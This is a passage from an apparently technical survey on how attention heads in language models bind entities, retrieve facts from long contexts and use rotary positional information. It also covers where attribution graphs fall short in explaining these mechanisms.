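The researchers then swapped the keys of the correct box and another box, but only within one of these subspaces. Swapping either the order or the object's identity moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swaps within random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. Because the researchers changed only the keys and measured attention, this is the most direct evidence that heads use both order and identity to choose a token. They did not look for the reflexive mechanism, which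 should matter less here because the answer comes after the object.

The same subspaces can also split an attention score on a single prompt:

score = score_order + score_lexical + remainder

In one example, the head depended more on the object's identity than on order. Order also added some to the attention score of one wrong box, and object identity added some to the score of another, errors that softmax can hide. The split between order and object is somewhat arbitrary, because if the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever one the researchers remove first, which was order here.

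### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Some questions require several lookups in a row. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. They describe the model's method as a series of lookbacks. In a lookback, the model puts one copy of a piece of information (the address) at an earlier token, beside the information it may need (the payload), and another copy (the pointer) at a later token. The pointer enters the later token's query and the address enters the earlier token's key, so an attention head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload through its OV circuit.

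For these stories, the model appears to use two lookbacks. It numbers each character, container and drink by order of mention. The first lookback uses the numbers of the character and container to find the number of the drink. The second uses the drink's number to find the drink itself. A value in the first lookback therefore becomes part of a query in the second.

A patch at the final token separated these stages. In the original story the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the answer was "coffee". In the contrast story the drinks were different, and the answer was the first one, "tea". When the researchers patched the final token from the contrast story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they patched it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, though this was the right answer to neither story.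 If the patch had carried the drink itself, the model would have answered "tea", so in these layers the final token must contain a reference to the first drink.

In another experiment, some stories stated whether one character could see the other's actions. The researchers could change whether the model treated a character as knowing about a drink by patching the sentence about visibility in layers 10 to 23, or the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens did. This is expected if the sentence contains the key and the later tokens contain the query, because replacing only one leaves the pointer and address mismatched.

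Prakash and colleagues patched tokens, not the queries and keys of particular heads, so their claim that the lookbacks run through QK circuits is a well-supported inference from the layers and tokens where the patches worked.

### When the contents of boxes change

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts in which the pairs change, unlike in the stories above. For example, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, and then the contents of R and S are swapped. The model is asked what box R contains now.

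The patching results suggest that models keep the original pairs and apply the swap when they process the question, rather than updating their record of every box at the swap sentence. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the final token, without passing through an updated representation of box R, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question.

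The researchers then used path patching, testing queries and values separately, to find the heads responsible. In Gemma-2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The researchers took the names and order of the groups of heads partly from an earlier study of entity tracking, so the division into stages is less certain than the importance of the heads.

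Oh and Demberg tested selection in one group of heads by replacing only their attention patterns at the final token with patterns from a contrast prompt, leaving the values unchanged. When the contrast prompt required the object in the first position, the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. In a control, the contrast prompt had different objects but the same correct position, and the logit of its answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The patterns therefore carry the choice of position and almost no information about the object.

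According to the path patching, these heads supply part of the query for later heads, which copy the object. A frozen graph would show "sock" being copied but would do little to explain why the answer isn't "rabbit", because the swap sentence changes the answer mainly by changing where heads attend.

The binding signal appeared in both queries and keys in the Gemma models, but mainly in keys in the Llama models. A finding about queries in one model family may therefore not apply to another, even for the same task.

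### Variables in programs

In the program "a = 3, b = a, print b", printing b requires looking up b, finding a, and then looking up a. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on programs of this kind. Each had 16 assignments and a final query for one variable's value. Finding that value took one to four steps, or hops, and other assignments were distractors.

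One of their examples contains the assignments b = 8, q = b and z = q, followed by the query "#z:". The table shows how the model could follow this chain. The value column and the heads (written as layer, then head) come from the patching experiments. The query and key columns are the most natural interpretation of those experiments.

| Token that reads | Its query contains | Token it reads | That token's key contains | Value copied | Main heads |
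|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "b" in q = b | b | "8" in b = 8 | b | 8 | 6.5, 7.7 |
| "q" in z = q | q | "b" in q = b | q | 8 | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| "z" in the last line | z | "q" in z = q | z | 8 | 7.2, 8.3, 9.4 |
| ":" in the last line | not established | "z" in the last line | not established | 8 | 11.2, 11.3, 11.7 |

For the keys to work, the model must first copy each line's variable name to the right-hand side of that line. The token "8", for example, has to contain the information that its line defines b. At the token "b" in the second line, the name b goes into the query that finds 8, and the name q, copied from the left of the line, goes into the key that the next line will match. Head 8.3 takes part in two of the hops, which suggests that the model has a general lookup operation rather than a separate one for each step.

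Attention value vectors carry the number 8 at every hop, so a frozen-attention graph could show its whole path. The graph would look like a complete explanation but would omit the variable names. If the program also contained "k = 5", changing "z = q" to "z = k" would change the answer from 8 to 5, yet the original program's graph would have no edge showing how "q" helped select the 8.

Most of Wu and colleagues' experiments have a similar limitation. Their contrast programs changed only the number at the start of the chain, which doesn't change where any head should attend, so the patches traced the content and not the addresses. The evidence for addresses comes from another experiment, in which they found 26 dimensions at the right-hand tokens that encode the name of the variable on the left and 10 that encode the number. Swapping only the name dimensions produced the predicted answer 87%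 of the time, and swapping only the number dimensions did so 92% of the time. The names were in place at the input to layer 6, just before the first hop. This supports the key column of the table, but the query column remains an inference.

The trace was also incomplete for programs with four hops, the longest chains. Patches lost their effect after the second assignment, even though the model answered more than 99.9% of all test programs correctly.

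### How the strategy changes during training

The model's accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model began to favor numbers in the first two lines, which often works because long chains tend to begin early in the program. At this stage, accuracy was above 90% when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. The model learned to follow chains in general only later in training, and accuracy then rose above 99%.

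The shortcut remains in the finished model. If the answer is on line 1 and the chain has at least two hops, the number moves to the final colon just after layer 1. Patching the colon at layer 2 succeeded more than 80% of the time on programs with the answer on line 1. The chain-following heads take over when the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

A frozen graph should be able to distinguish these strategies, because the number takes a different route in each. The shortcut would appear as an edge straight from line 1 to the colon, and the general method as a series of edges through the later assignments. But the graph couldn't explain how the model determines that the shortcut would fail.

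The small model moves values along the chain one assignment at a time, whereas the larger models in Oh and Demberg's study leave the original pairs in place until the question. This may be because the small model was trained only on assignments, so resolving each line in advance was always useful. The tasks also differ, since a swap changes existing pairs while an assignment adds a new one.

### Have attribution graphs recovered any of this?

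Researchers found every mechanism in this section using prompts designed to test a particular idea. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted averages for different pairs, Lee and colleagues compared matching and mismatched properties, and the other groups patched activations between contrasting stories, lists or programs. The prompt design determines what an experiment can find. For example, the positional mechanism looked sufficient until researchers built prompts with many groups in which order, name and pointer each led to a different answer.

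An attribution graph needs no such design, so it could in principle reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to test. But no published attribution graph seems to have recovered binding IDs, the three retrieval mechanisms or a chain of variable lookups, either with frozen attention alone or QK attribution. In their review of the method, Lindsey and colleagues list variable binding as an open question and mention that researchers have studied entity binding with probes and interventions.

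The closest attempt is the multiple-choice example from Kamath and colleagues. They hypothesize a binding step in which information about the letter "B" moves to "1945" so that a later head can retrieve it. In Prakash and colleagues' terms, the letter is a payload. But the address is a "correct answer" feature, which concerns the option's meaning, not its link to a letter. The experiments confirmed that this feature guides attention but left the binding of letter and option largely untested.

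QK attribution would be a natural way to look for the mechanisms on a single prompt. For "What does Joe love?", a positional match should appear as an interaction between two "second group" features, and a lexical match as one between "Joe" in the query and "belongs to Joe" in the key. This works only if a sparse autoencoder has learned such features, and *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that. In that study, a two-layer attention-only model learned to retrieve facts by matching an address made of an entity and a relation. A simple classifier could read the combined address perfectly, and patching it changed the model's answer. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations didn't represent the address as clean individual features, even though the model still performed perfectly with their reconstructions.

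In that case, the autoencoders preserved the information the model needed, so the difficulty isn't reconstruction error. A QK attribution based on them could account for nearly the whole score and still divide the address among many pairs of features with no obvious meaning. The model was tiny and the task artificial, so larger models may be easier or harder to interpret. But binding vectors in LLaMA could cause similar trouble. Feng and Steinhardt found that they form a continuous space, in which a mixture of two binding vectors also works as a binding vector if it is far enough from the others in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures of this kind into separate features. For addition, attribution graphs showed features resembling entries in a lookup table, where researchers using other methods had found a helix.

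## Retrieval from long contexts

A question about a long document may depend on a single sentence among thousands. To answer it from the text, a language model has to find that sentence and bring its content to the position where the answer begins. Finding the sentence resembles entity binding, but the model has to reject far more tokens.

The usual test of long-context retrieval, needle in a haystack, hides an unrelated sentence (the needle) in a long text and then asks about it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test to look for the attention heads responsible for retrieval. One of their needles is the claim that nothing in San Francisco beats eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

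### Retrieval heads

While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and matches the one the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it covers in this way:

retrieval score = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle, and g_h is the set of tokens credited to head h. The researchers averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In models from four families, only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45–73% scored zero. Further training for chat or longer texts changed the scores little.

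The score compares where a head attends with what the model writes, so it doesn't prove that the model relies on the head. Disabling heads gives better evidence. With the 50 highest-scoring heads disabled, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test, while disabling random heads did much less damage. The models still wrote fluently, but they made up answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. With fewer heads disabled, a model might retrieve only part of the needle, such as the sandwich, and miss the park.

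Wu and colleagues also asked Mistral-7B about recent news articles, whose contents it couldn't have memorized. Disabling retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in two versions of the test. Disabling them had little effect on exam questions that the model answered directly from memory.

The model sometimes failed even with every head intact. In some cases, the retrieval heads attended to the wrong part of the text. When the model made up an answer, they mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which often receives attention without supplying much information. The attention patterns show that the heads attended to the wrong tokens, but they don't explain why this happened.

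### Heads chosen by their response to the question

A high retrieval score doesn't show that a head found the needle in the first place. Once the model has written the needle's first few words, an induction head can find the next word by matching them to the same words in the context, without using the question.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention each head gives the relevant passage while the model reads the question:

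QRscore = (1/|q|) Σ_(t in q) Σ_(s in d*) A_ts

Here q is the question, d* is the relevant passage and A is the head's attention pattern. The researchers selected heads using 70 questions about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by the original score. Disabling the new set almost eliminated the model's ability to find needles, while disabling the original set reduced it much less. *DySCO* (2026) describes the difference as one between looking up meaning and copying exact tokens.

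The attention of these heads can also be used to rank passages by relevance. On the chat histories, 16 of the new heads reached a recall of 85.6%, compared with 81.5% for the original retrieval heads and 73.2% for all heads. Heads chosen by applying the new score to needle tests reached 83.4%, so the new score and the more natural data both helped. *Re³Rank* (2026) also takes its ranking from attention instead of asking the model to write one.

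Some passages attract attention whatever the question is. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues subtract the attention each passage receives when the question is just "N/A". *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a similar subtraction to select heads in models that process images as well as text. When the document comes before the question, changing the question can't change the document's keys, so the difference in attention must come from the question's tokens, mainly through their queries. This is good evidence that the question guides the selection of passages, but it doesn't identify which query features match which passage features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand the mechanism.

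A model can also find the right passage without using it well. In a task that involved checking claims about books, the new heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ranked 94.6% of the relevant chapters in the top five, close to the 98.2% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Given those top five chapters, the small model judged only 24.4% of the claims correctly, while the large one judged 74.1% correctly.

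### Circuits for extractive question answering

In extractive question answering, the answer consists of words taken from the supplied text. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) traced how three open models do this, using passages that contradict well-known facts. One passage places Vinson Massif, Antarctica's highest mountain, in Africa, so a model that answers "Africa" must have used it.

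The researchers patched the direct paths from attention heads at the final token to the output, using activations from prompts with a different subject and answer. Patching about ten heads was enough to reduce the average probability of the passage's answer below 5%. When the models answered from memory instead, the researchers had to patch more than 30 heads for a comparably strong effect, and few of the most important heads were the same in both cases.

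The heads in the passage circuit differ in how precisely they attend to the answer. In the examples from Vicuna-7B, head 18.30 attended almost entirely to the answer. In Llama-3-8B, heads 17.24 and 27.20 attended to the answer more than to any other part of the passage, but also to the first token of the prompt. Other heads in these circuits spread their attention over unrelated words or gave much of it to the final token.

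Basu and colleagues used the most precise heads to build AttnAttrib, a method for citing sources. For each token of the answer, it uses one head's attention pattern to find the sentence containing the highest weight. It then ranks these sentences by weight and returns the top few. This requires no computation beyond the run that produced the answer. In two examples where the answer appeared several times in the text, the method selected the mention that supported it. It was less reliable for questions that combine several facts. For Llama-3-8B, its F1 score fell from 0.59 with one step of reasoning to 0.43 with five.

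An attention pattern alone can't establish that the model used what a head read. When the models answered from memory, the citation head still attended strongly to where the answer belonged in the passage. For longer answers, the researchers therefore deleted the cited sentences and measured how much the probability of the original response changed. The edges of a frozen graph depend on the copied content as well as the attention weight, so the graph could also show that a passage received attention but contributed little to the answer.

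Neither an attention pattern nor a frozen graph explains why a passage received more attention than other passages. Basu and colleagues showed that the amount of attention matters: when they multiplied the highest attention scores in the passage by ten, in three layers, the models gave the passage's answer to 92% of the questions they had answered from memory. To learn what normally sets those scores, researchers would have to trace the components that feed these heads. The team began this work for Llama-3-8B but left a detailed study for later.

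### One strong match and many weak rivals

Let s be the attention score of the relevant token and r_i the scores of its rivals. The relevant token's attention weight is

A = e^s / (e^s + Σ_i e^(r_i))

The table shows what happens if the relevant token has a score of 8 and every rival has a score of 0.

| Number of rivals | Weight on the match | Weight on each rival | Weight on all rivals together |
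|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.968 | 0.0003 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 0.749 | 0.0003 | 0.251 |
| 10,000 | 0.230 | 0.00008 | 0.770 |
| 100,000 | 0.029 | 0.00001 | 0.971 |

In every row, the match has almost 3,000 times as much weight as any single rival. QK attribution would split its score of 8 into the same pairs of features each time, and comparing it with any one rival would always give a difference of 8. Neither explains why the head reads the match clearly in a short text and hardly at all in a long one. The reason becomes visible if the formula is rearranged:

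log(A / (1 − A)) = s − log Σ_i e^(r_i)

The last term combines the scores of all the non-matching tokens, so explaining the weight requires explaining that term too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that if N non-matching tokens have equal scores, the matching token's score must be about ln N higher to keep half the attention. For 100,000 non-matching tokens, the difference is about 11.5.

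Freezing the attention pattern hides the influence of competing tokens. If half of the 10,000 competing tokens were removed, the weight on the matching token would rise from 0.230 to 0.374, and the head would copy 63% more from it. The frozen graph predicts no increase.

### How strongly real passages compete

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) distinguishes failures where a single rival outscores the evidence from failures where many rivals together dilute it. An attention pattern immediately shows a single winning rival. Dilution is harder to explain because real rivals have very different scores.

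Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured some of these scores in Llama-3.1-8B. They hid a relevant passage among "easy" distractors, which repeat simple sentences about grass and sky, and "hard" ones, which are about the right topic but don't contain the answer. In the retrieval heads, the relevant passage's average score was 7 to 10 points higher than that of easy distractors, but only 2 or 3 points higher than that of hard ones. The average gap between the two kinds was 5.83, so a hard token adds about e^5.83, or 340, times as much to the softmax total as an easy one. If 10% of the distractors are hard, they contribute about 97% of what all the distractors add to that total.

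The first few hard distractors should therefore cause most of the loss of accuracy. In one test with 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of hard distractors accounted for 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss. The factor of 340 is approximate because it comes from average scores, and softmax gives extra influence to a few unusually high ones. Gao and colleagues also selected the heads by their raw scores, so a head that gives every token a high score could have been selected.

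Another of their experiments fits the explanation less well. They started with about 131,000 tokens and removed either hard distractors or random Wikipedia passages. As the text shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both cases. If hard distractors were the main competitors for attention, removing them should have helped much more. Random passages may compete more strongly than the repeated sentences used to measure the gap, or long texts may cause problems unrelated to competition for attention.

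Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, tested dilution more directly. They trained a small model to name which of 256 documents best answers a question. On a set of web search questions, it was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents but 0.2% of the time with 10,000, or about a million tokens. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output's overall size barely changed. Individual heads also became less reliable, but they still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it.

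The researchers then multiplied the model's attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens the gap between the matching document's score and the others in larger collections. They also limited how many documents the intermediate layers could attend to. With 10,000 documents, these changes raised accuracy from 0.2% to 20.0%, which is strong evidence that dilution had caused much of the collapse. A conventional search model built from the same base model reached 20.2%, so much of the remaining difficulty probably lies in telling similar documents apart.

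Replacing softmax would change what an explanation of attention weights has to include. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. Removing a zero-weight token doesn't change the other weights, so the explanation could leave it out.

### The size of the graph

In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues listed scaling attribution graphs to thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open question, and asked whether such graphs would depend on a few token positions or many. For retrieval, the answer may differ between the copied content and the attention that selects it. The content can come from one short passage, even when thousands of tokens influence how much attention that passage gets.

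With 128 active features per token in each of four layers, a 250-token conversation has about 128,000 possible nodes. At the same rate, a 100,000-token document would have about 51 million, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. QK attribution already takes a lot of compute for short prompts. With 100 active features per token, it would produce about a billion terms for one head attending from a single position to the whole document.

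Researchers usually limit the size of their graphs. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skips prompts longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features. Yang and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an H100, a data-center processor, for one simple question about an image, with a limit of 7,500 features. In a 100,000-token document, that limit would allow about one feature for every 13 tokens.

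*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reduces the number of nodes by averaging the residual stream over each turn of a conversation before extracting features. If the 250-token example had ten turns, it would need about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000. For a real 14-turn conversation, the method produced 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, which pruning reduced to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges.

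The researchers also tested whether such graphs can identify the relevant part of a prompt. They wrote instructions in 12 paragraphs and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication problem, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. The attribution therefore shifts with the question, but so slightly that the relevant paragraph would be hard to pick out without the neutral question for comparison.

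Averaging is also poorly suited to finding a short fact in a long context, because a ten-token fact makes up only 1% of the average over a 1,000-token turn. The method doesn't split attention scores into their causes, and its edges predicted the effects of interventions less well in longer conversations.

A more selective approach would first find the retrieval heads, then apply QK attribution only to the relevant passage and its strongest rivals. It could group the remaining tokens by type, as in the comparison of easy and hard distractors, so that the explanation still includes their combined effect. No published study seems to have done this for a long document.

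## Attention driven by position: previous tokens, order and counting

Retrieval heads find a passage mainly by its content. Other heads attend to a token because of its position, for example one place back, second in a pair, or at the last line break. These heads pose a separate problem for attribution graphs because rotary embeddings keep part of what determines where they attend out of the residual stream.

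### How distance enters the score

GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so a sparse autoencoder can learn features for position. Rotary embeddings, which most newer models use, act inside each head instead. The head splits its query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head multiplies query by key, only the difference between the two rotations remains. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) write the score as a sum over pairs:

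score(t, s) = Σ_m q_mᵀ ρ((s − t) g_m) k_m

Here q_m and k_m are the m-th pairs of the query and key before rotation, ρ(a) is a rotation by angle a, and g_m is the speed of that pair. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

If φ_m is the angle from k_m to q_m and n = t − s is the distance between the tokens, each pair contributes

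|q_m| |k_m| cos(φ_m + n g_m)

This is largest when φ_m = −n g_m, so a head can give its highest score to tokens a given distance n back if its queries and keys are at the corresponding angles to each other. For the previous token, this means φ_m = −g_m. The table shows the scores for such a head if every pair has a strength |q_m| |k_m| of 10.

| Distance | One pair, turning 1 radian per token | With a second pair, turning 0.5 radians |
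|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| 3 | −4.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 9.6 | −0.3 |
| 14 | 9.1 | 18.8 |

With only one pair and five tokens, at distances 0 to 4, the previous token gets a weight of 0.98. But a token at distance 7 would also get a large weight, because it is six radians further on, which is nearly a full turn. A second pair fixes the problem at distance 7 but leaves a similar one at distance 14. Heads in Gemma 7B have 128 pairs with different speeds, which makes such coincidences much easier to avoid.

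Every token in this example has the same key, and the query is the same at every position, so the words don't explain which token is attended to. QK attribution would assign the whole score to the query's constant bias paired with the key's constant bias, a term whose size would depend on the distance between the two positions.

### Making position visible

One way to handle the rotation is to include it in the QK matrix, which then differs for every distance. The contribution of two features becomes a_i a_j f_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(s−t) W_K f_j, so position changes the size of every term instead of adding a separate one. A researcher can measure how much the contribution depends on distance by holding the features constant and recomputing it at other distances.

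ACC++, the method that removes signals until a head looks away, instead folds the rotation into the token vectors. Franco and colleagues replace each vector on the query side with

x̃_t = W_Q⁺ R_t W_Q x_t

where R_t is the rotation for position t and W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q, a matrix for which W_Q W_Q⁺ is the identity. Multiplying x̃_t by W_Q then gives the rotated query, and the same substitution with W_K gives the rotated key. ACC++ therefore needs only one singular value decomposition per head, but a difference in position now looks like a difference in content.

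Some models rotate only part of each query and key. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that their attention scores are the sum of a part that depends on the distance between tokens and a part that doesn't. Researchers can't separate the two as cleanly in a fully rotary model.

A LessWrong post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, measures the bias term. It uses a sparse autoencoder's bias as a stand-in for the average residual stream and computes the query–key product of that bias with itself at different distances. In one layer of Gemma 2, this suggests that head 0 is mostly a previous-token head, while the other heads' scores fall more slowly with distance. The calculation shows what a head does by default, before any particular word changes its score.

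### How positional are previous-token heads?

Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B that seem to attend by position alone. In the first layer, head 8 attends to the previous token and head 5 to the current one. Both use the fastest-rotating pairs much more than other heads do. The calculation above would suggest this, because only fast rotation separates neighboring tokens sharply. The researchers also proved that a head without position information can't learn either pattern. If a word occurs twice, both copies have the same key, so the head can't favor the one next to the current token.

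Another head in Gemma 7B uses both position and content. At each token, it attends to the previous token if that is an apostrophe, as at the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise to the token that marks the start of the text. Fast pairs seem to detect the adjacent apostrophe, while a slow pair supports attention to the start token.

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) measures the general mixture of positional and symbolic attention by swapping parts of the input. A head is positional if its scores stay with the positions and symbolic if they move with the content. Only a head that attends equally everywhere can be fully both. The tests used open models and prompts listing 256 people and their favorite colors. In Gemma-2 2B, early heads were mostly positional and late heads mostly symbolic, though some scored high on both. Slow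 pairs were associated with symbolic behavior and moderately fast ones with positional behavior. The classification describes a head on a given input, and the balance also varied with the place in the list that the question asked about.

In experiments on two-layer models (described in the section on induction), a pattern that attends only to the previous token could replace the real attention pattern with almost no loss. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, however, Kamath and colleagues found that interactions between "first name" and title features made up most of the attention score from "Sally" to "Aunt". These results could both hold if a head attends to the previous token by default and attends more strongly when a name follows a title. But the attribution left out position, so we can't tell from it how much of the preference for "Aunt" came from the word's meaning.

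A better test would keep both words and change the distance between them. The head's attention would depend largely on content if it still attended to "Aunt" from several tokens away, and largely on position if it attended to whatever came immediately before "Sally". Nobody has reported this test for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Position affects even heads that match meaning. The slowest pair turns by only about 0.01 radians over 100 tokens, which hardly disturbs a match, but over 128,000 tokens at the standard speed it makes about two full turns. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this is why Llama 3, which accepts texts of that length, uses slower rotations.

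### Looking a set number of places back

In some tasks, the text determines how far back the model must look. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a small rotary model, with one head in each of its 12 layers, on two kinds of puzzle. In one, the model reads a number, jumps back that many places, and repeats this until it reaches a letter. In the other, it follows a chain of matching letters. Both puzzles needed symbolic heads, but only the number puzzle also needed positional ones.

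The positional heads work much like the previous-token head in the table, except that each number produces a query at a different angle. The keys all point in roughly the same direction, and a "2" produces a query that lines up with the key two places back. QK attribution could therefore trace the attention to the "2", but it would pair this feature with a constant on the key side. That pair exists for every token the head could attend to, and only the rotation makes it large at distance 2.

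In one example, the last token, a "2", attended two places back in layers 1 to 3. The head copied nothing in layers 1 and 2 because the letter to be copied hadn't reached that position yet, and copied it in layer 3. A frozen graph should show this timing correctly, since its edges depend on content as well as attention, but it would have no edge from the "2" for its role in choosing the distance.

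Models could also solve the letter puzzle on much longer inputs than the number puzzle. A head can match letters at any distance, but a positional head needs a separate query angle for each position it might have to attend to.

In the earlier study, slow rotation caused another problem in a one-head model trained to return the item at a requested position. If the rotation was too slow, accuracy was worst for positions in the middle, because neighbors then have nearly equal scores and the model can confuse a middle item with those on either side. This resembles the loss of precision for middle groups in entity binding, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

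The two kinds of attention can also work together. If a name occurs twice and the model needs its latest occurrence, content alone gives a tie and position alone doesn't find the name. Urrutia and colleagues proved that one head can solve this by using a pair that doesn't rotate to match the symbol and a pair that rotates slowly to favor the nearer copy. An induction head might choose between Aunt Sally and Aunt Jane this way, but the proof doesn't show that heads in language models do.

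### First name, second name

In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small relies heavily on a signal about where the repeated name first appeared. Path patching suggested that this signal encodes relative position. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* re-examined the circuit with sparse autoencoders and found that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". In "Mary and John", the first name is also the one before "and", so swapping the names can't distinguish the two explanations.

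The difference matters for attribution because a rule based on "and" can have a feature that an earlier head writes at the name and a later head reads, while a rule based purely on rotary distance wouldn't have one. The "second item in a parallel pair" signal that ACC++ found in GPT-2 small would fit a rule based on "and". In the prompt about Jack and Kelly, head 8.6 also writes this signal at the final "to", where it matches the one at "Kelly" and so leads name mover 9.9 to attend to that name.

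Circuit searches that ignore position work poorly on such a mechanism because the same signal means different things at different tokens. Opposite effects at the first and second name can cancel, and Haklay and colleagues measured this cancellation in this task. A position-blind circuit must also include a connection at every token or at none, so it can't represent a head that matters only at the second mention of a name.

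Even when the tokens are separated, averaging can mix prompts with different name orders. Researchers usually label the names by role, such as "indirect object" and "repeated name". If the indirect object comes first in half the prompts and second in the other half, an average over these roles combines both orders. The signals that reach head 9.9 differ between the two orders, so the average could hide both. Labels such as "first name" and "second name", or a separate circuit for each order, would avoid this.

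### Knowing when to break a line

The most detailed study of position concerns the number of characters in a line, which isn't written anywhere in the text. Many texts, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

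In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last one, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The continuation " aluminum." needs ten more, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The model starts counting the characters in a line with several heads in the first layer. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the last line break. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head makes this change after about four tokens, and others make it earlier or later. A token has about four characters on average, so whether a head still attends to the break roughly indicates how long the line is so far. The OV circuit then adjusts the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an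 R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

These heads measure position in the line mainly through their attention patterns. A frozen graph could show count features receiving input from the line break early in a line and from recent words later on. But it would take the shift between these sources as given, even though that shift encodes how far along the line the model is.

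The model represents the character count with ten overlapping features. On the word "called", for example, one feature for about 35 to 55 characters and another for about 45 to 65 are both active. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a curve, something like a helix. Six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Researchers call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, here the count, specifies each point on it. Each feature is active along one stretch of the curve.

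The curve's shape makes a comparison possible that a straight line would not. If the count i and the width k were each a single number, a head could only multiply them, and the score would keep growing as either one increased. Suppose instead that both lie on a circle, at angles ωi and ωk, and that the QK matrix rotates one of them by ωε. The attention score is then proportional to

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

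It peaks when ε characters remain (k − i = ε). The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same. Rotary embeddings also use this principle, but here the rotation is in the trained weights and the quantities are in the residual stream, where features can represent them.

Boundary heads are attention heads that compare the current count with the line width. Their keys contain the line width, which the model stores at line breaks, and their queries contain the current count. When the count is slightly below the width, these heads attend to the line break. The same weights do this for any line width.

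The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. For example, one head produces similar outputs when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The model uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their combined outputs distinguish all the values in the relevant range.

Later features combine the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the expected word to determine whether the word fits. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary had an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature in the graph responds when the next word would be too long. Its two largest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and one that detects the approaching end of the line.

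### What the graph showed and what it hid

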